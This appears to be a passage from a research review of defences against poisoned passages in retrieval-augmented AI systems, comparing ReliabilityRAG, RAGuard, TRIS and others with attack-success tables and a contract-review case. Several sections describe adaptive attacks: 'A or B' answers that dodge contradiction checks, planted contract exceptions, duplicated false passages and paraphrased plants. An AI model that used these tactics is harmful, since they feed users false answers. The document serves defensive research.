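This procedure keeps exactly the genuine passages if the contradiction checks never err, the genuine passages agree with each other, and fewer than half of all the passages are malicious. Any candidate set containing a malicious passage must exclude every genuine one, so it is smaller than the set of genuine passages and the procedure doesn't choose it.

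The researchers tested false facts and embedded instructions. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on 100 questions about the news when one of ten retrieved passages contained a false fact. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence.

| Model | Defence | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 64 | 43 | 17 |
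| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

When there was no attack, the defence lowered scores by at most one point on these questions, on NQ and on a biography-writing task. It raised Mistral's typical response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

The contradiction checks may contribute less to the defence than its design suggests. In a test with embedded instructions, Shen and colleagues randomised the checks by reversing each verdict with a probability of one half. Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 55% when the attack was ranked first and from 60% to 51% when it was ranked last. Without any defence, accuracy was 49% with the attack first and 12% with it last. Much of the protection against low-ranked attacks must therefore come from something else, probably from dropping passages that give no answer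 and writing the final answer from fewer passages.

Shen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the contradiction check. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the attacker can make a passage produce the answer "A or B", which rarely counts as a contradiction of A. They tested this on a version of the system that handles 50 passages by repeatedly sampling pairs, favouring higher-ranked passages. With the malicious passage ranked first, the system selected it for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%, but accuracy did not fall (57.8%, compared with 55.2% under the ordinary attack). Including A to get past the check weakened the attack, because the model often chose A when it saw "A or B" beside passages that supported A.

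A contract would give an attacker better options. A planted exception, such as one removing the cap for "Commercial Adjustments", can avoid contradicting the clause that sets the cap, and contracts contain many genuine exceptions. A contract may also state its cap only once. If there is one true clause and one false one, there is no majority, so the higher-ranked clause determines the answer. A drafter who has guessed the rationale may be able to make the false clause rank higher.

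### Filtering in layers

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) train the encoder, rather than the language model, on adversarial negatives. They had a language model rewrite genuine passages to contain false facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning, then trained the encoder to place each genuine passage closer to the question than its rewrite. A similar method could train METEORA's encoder, with rationales in place of questions.

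The second layer of RAGuard removes one passage at a time and has the model answer again. Each passage gets the score

(1 − *s*) + 0.5 · max(0, Δ*H*)

where *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H* is the fall in the model's uncertainty when the passage is gone. The system discards the passage with the highest score. With five passages, this takes six calls to the model before the final answer. The table gives results on NQ with 10% of the data poisoned. An attack counts as successful if the false passage outranks the genuine one and misleads the model.

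| Defence | Genuine passage in the top five, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 10.1 |
| Trained encoder | 31.9 | 7.2 |
| Removal test | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| Both | 31.4 | 0.0 |

These success rates match seven, five and zero successes in 69 questions. If those are the counts, the encoder's apparent benefit is two questions, and a true rate of about 4% could still produce zero successes. At 5% poisoning, the trained encoder did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The ordinary encoder found 28.2% of the genuine passages in a clean collection, so retrieval was poor even without poisoning.

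Kumar and colleagues tested no adaptive attacker, but they point out that one could simply plant two passages making the same false claim, so that removing either leaves the answer unchanged. They also warn that the test can flag a genuine passage containing a unique fact. This is a problem for contract review. If the model has correctly relied on the only liability clause, removing that clause changes the answer more than removing anything else, so the filter may discard it.

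TRIS, the defence by Bin Munir and colleagues, uses three layers. It embeds the retrieved passages with a second encoder and keeps the largest cluster, then discards passages whose opening words closely match the question. A language model can also compare each remaining passage with what it learned in training. The table shows attack success rates (%) on NQ for passages that repeat the question and for passages optimised against the retriever.

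| Layers | Repeated question | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 74 |
| Clustering | 33 | 57 |
| Wording filter | 4 | 71 |
| Knowledge check | 68 | 71 |
| Clustering and wording filter | 3 | 53 |
| Clustering and knowledge check | 11 | 28 |
| All three | 9 | 28 |

Using all three layers was worse against repeated questions than using the first two, because the third, the knowledge check, sometimes discarded genuine passages. Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence's design but not its settings. Paraphrasing the question got almost every planted passage past the wording filter, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two layers. Turning on the knowledge check cut that to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

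The accuracy loss on clean data is hard to isolate. With the first two layers, the system answered 74% of NQ questions correctly under the simple attack, compared with 76% for an undefended system without an attack. On HotpotQA, the figures were 58% and 74%.

TRIS would probably protect contract searches less well. An attacker targeting the rationale has no reason to copy the question's wording, so the wording filter would catch little. The knowledge check works only when the model learned the answer in training, and it won't have learned the terms of a private contract. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested the check on ten events that happened after the model was trained, it abstained every time.

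### A verifier with different criteria

To keep one passage from defeating both of METEORA's checks, developers could build the verifier from a different model or give it criteria that do not come from the rationales. For the liability question, the verifier could compare the full text of each selected clause with the others, or compare the contract with an earlier draft.

TRIS includes a small test of whether encoders with different origins help. Its second encoder was meant to place planted passages differently from the retriever's encoder. When the researchers used the retriever's encoder for both jobs, attack success rose from 32% to 33% on NQ and from 44% to 53% on HotpotQA. With 100 questions, the HotpotQA difference could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the separate encoder was not the source of the measured benefit, although a test this small could miss a moderate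 effect. This fits the evidence on language models, where mixing families lowered shared errors only a little.

*Safe RAG by RAG* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the verifier its own evidence. One trained component of the system, RAG2RAG, searches both the possibly poisoned collection and a separate store of laws, textbooks and ethical guidance. A second component assesses the risks in the results and advises the answering model. Against injected instructions from an existing benchmark, this lowered attack success from 94% to zero. Against PoisonedRAG's false facts, attack success fell from 62% to 15%, but it was 5% with TrustRAG, an earlier defence. General guidance on what is lawful or safe probably helps more with spotting a harmful instruction than with checking an ordinary fact.

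Neither study measured how often the original component and the new check failed on the same inputs, so there is no direct evidence that independent verification reduces these joint failures in a system like METEORA. There is still good reason to test whether it does.

Withholding the rationales from METEORA's verifier could make matters worse, because the verifier rarely flagged poisoned chunks on any other ground. It might then fail far more often, even if its failures were less tied to the selector's. Adding a separate check would be safer. On the earlier estimate, a planted clause that fits the rationales has a 97% chance of passing the existing verifier. If the new check caught 30% of false clauses, whether or not they fit the rationales, that clause would have a 68% chance of passing both.

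The extra check would also discard some genuine clauses. If each of two checks independently keeps a genuine clause 90% of the time, both keep it only 81% of the time. A developer could lose fewer of them by having a person review a chunk when the checks disagree, instead of discarding it.

### Varying or hiding the rationales

An attacker who cannot predict a rationale cannot target it as precisely. Developers could make rationales less predictable by sampling them more randomly, rotating between generators or paraphrasing each rationale before searching. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest making filters unpredictable too, by rotating encoders and changing thresholds from query to query, but have not tested this.

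Varying the rationales within a query could help an attacker, because METEORA's selector guarantees a place to the best match for every rationale. Suppose a planted chunk has a 30% chance of being the best match for any one rationale. With three varied rationales whose results are independent, its chance of winning at least one place is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With three nearly identical rationales, the chance would stay close to 30%. The attacker would lose this advantage if the selector required a chunk to match several rationales. Varying the rationales between queries also avoids the problem, but it would still leave a common target if every sensible rationale about liability caps lies in the same region of the embedding space.

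Even if the rationales are hidden, an attacker can guess them. Choi and colleagues' attack on search agents still worked when the attacker could not see the agents' queries, though it was weaker in most tests. An attacker could similarly use METEORA's public prompt and starting model to generate plausible rationales.

Keeping rationales secret also removes a useful check, because a lawyer who can read the rationale may ask why the system looked for a liability cap under "Commercial Adjustments". Varying the rationales could make two searches of the same contract return different clauses. Developers could preserve an audit trail by recording the exact rationales behind each answer and showing them only to authorised reviewers, though ordinary users would have to trust those reviewers.

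### The defences compared

| Defence | Link broken | Best evidence | Important untested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | Model obeys embedded instructions | Fixed attacks fell to 1.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, but adaptive ones reached 85–95% | False clauses without instructions |
| SecPO with stronger training attacks | Model obeys embedded instructions | Adaptive attacks fell to 7–12% on the same model | False clauses without instructions |
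| Counterfactual pairs | Generator repeats accidental or planted cues | Helped with some style biases in reward models | Search rationales |
| ReliabilityRAG | False passage reaches the answering model | Accuracy held when an adaptive passage was selected more often | Planted exceptions to a single true clause |
| RAGuard | False passage ranks highly or changes the answer | No successes on a small NQ test | Several planted passages that agree |
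| TRIS | False passage passes the filters | Adaptive attacks fell from 32% to 15% with the knowledge check | Attackers who know the second encoder and thresholds |
| Independent verification | One passage defeats both selector and verifier | RAG2RAG lowered attack success, but joint failure was not measured | A tuned generator with a separate verifier |
| Varied or hidden rationales | Attacker predicts the search | Hiding queries weakened attacks on some search agents | Attackers who sample a copy of the generator |
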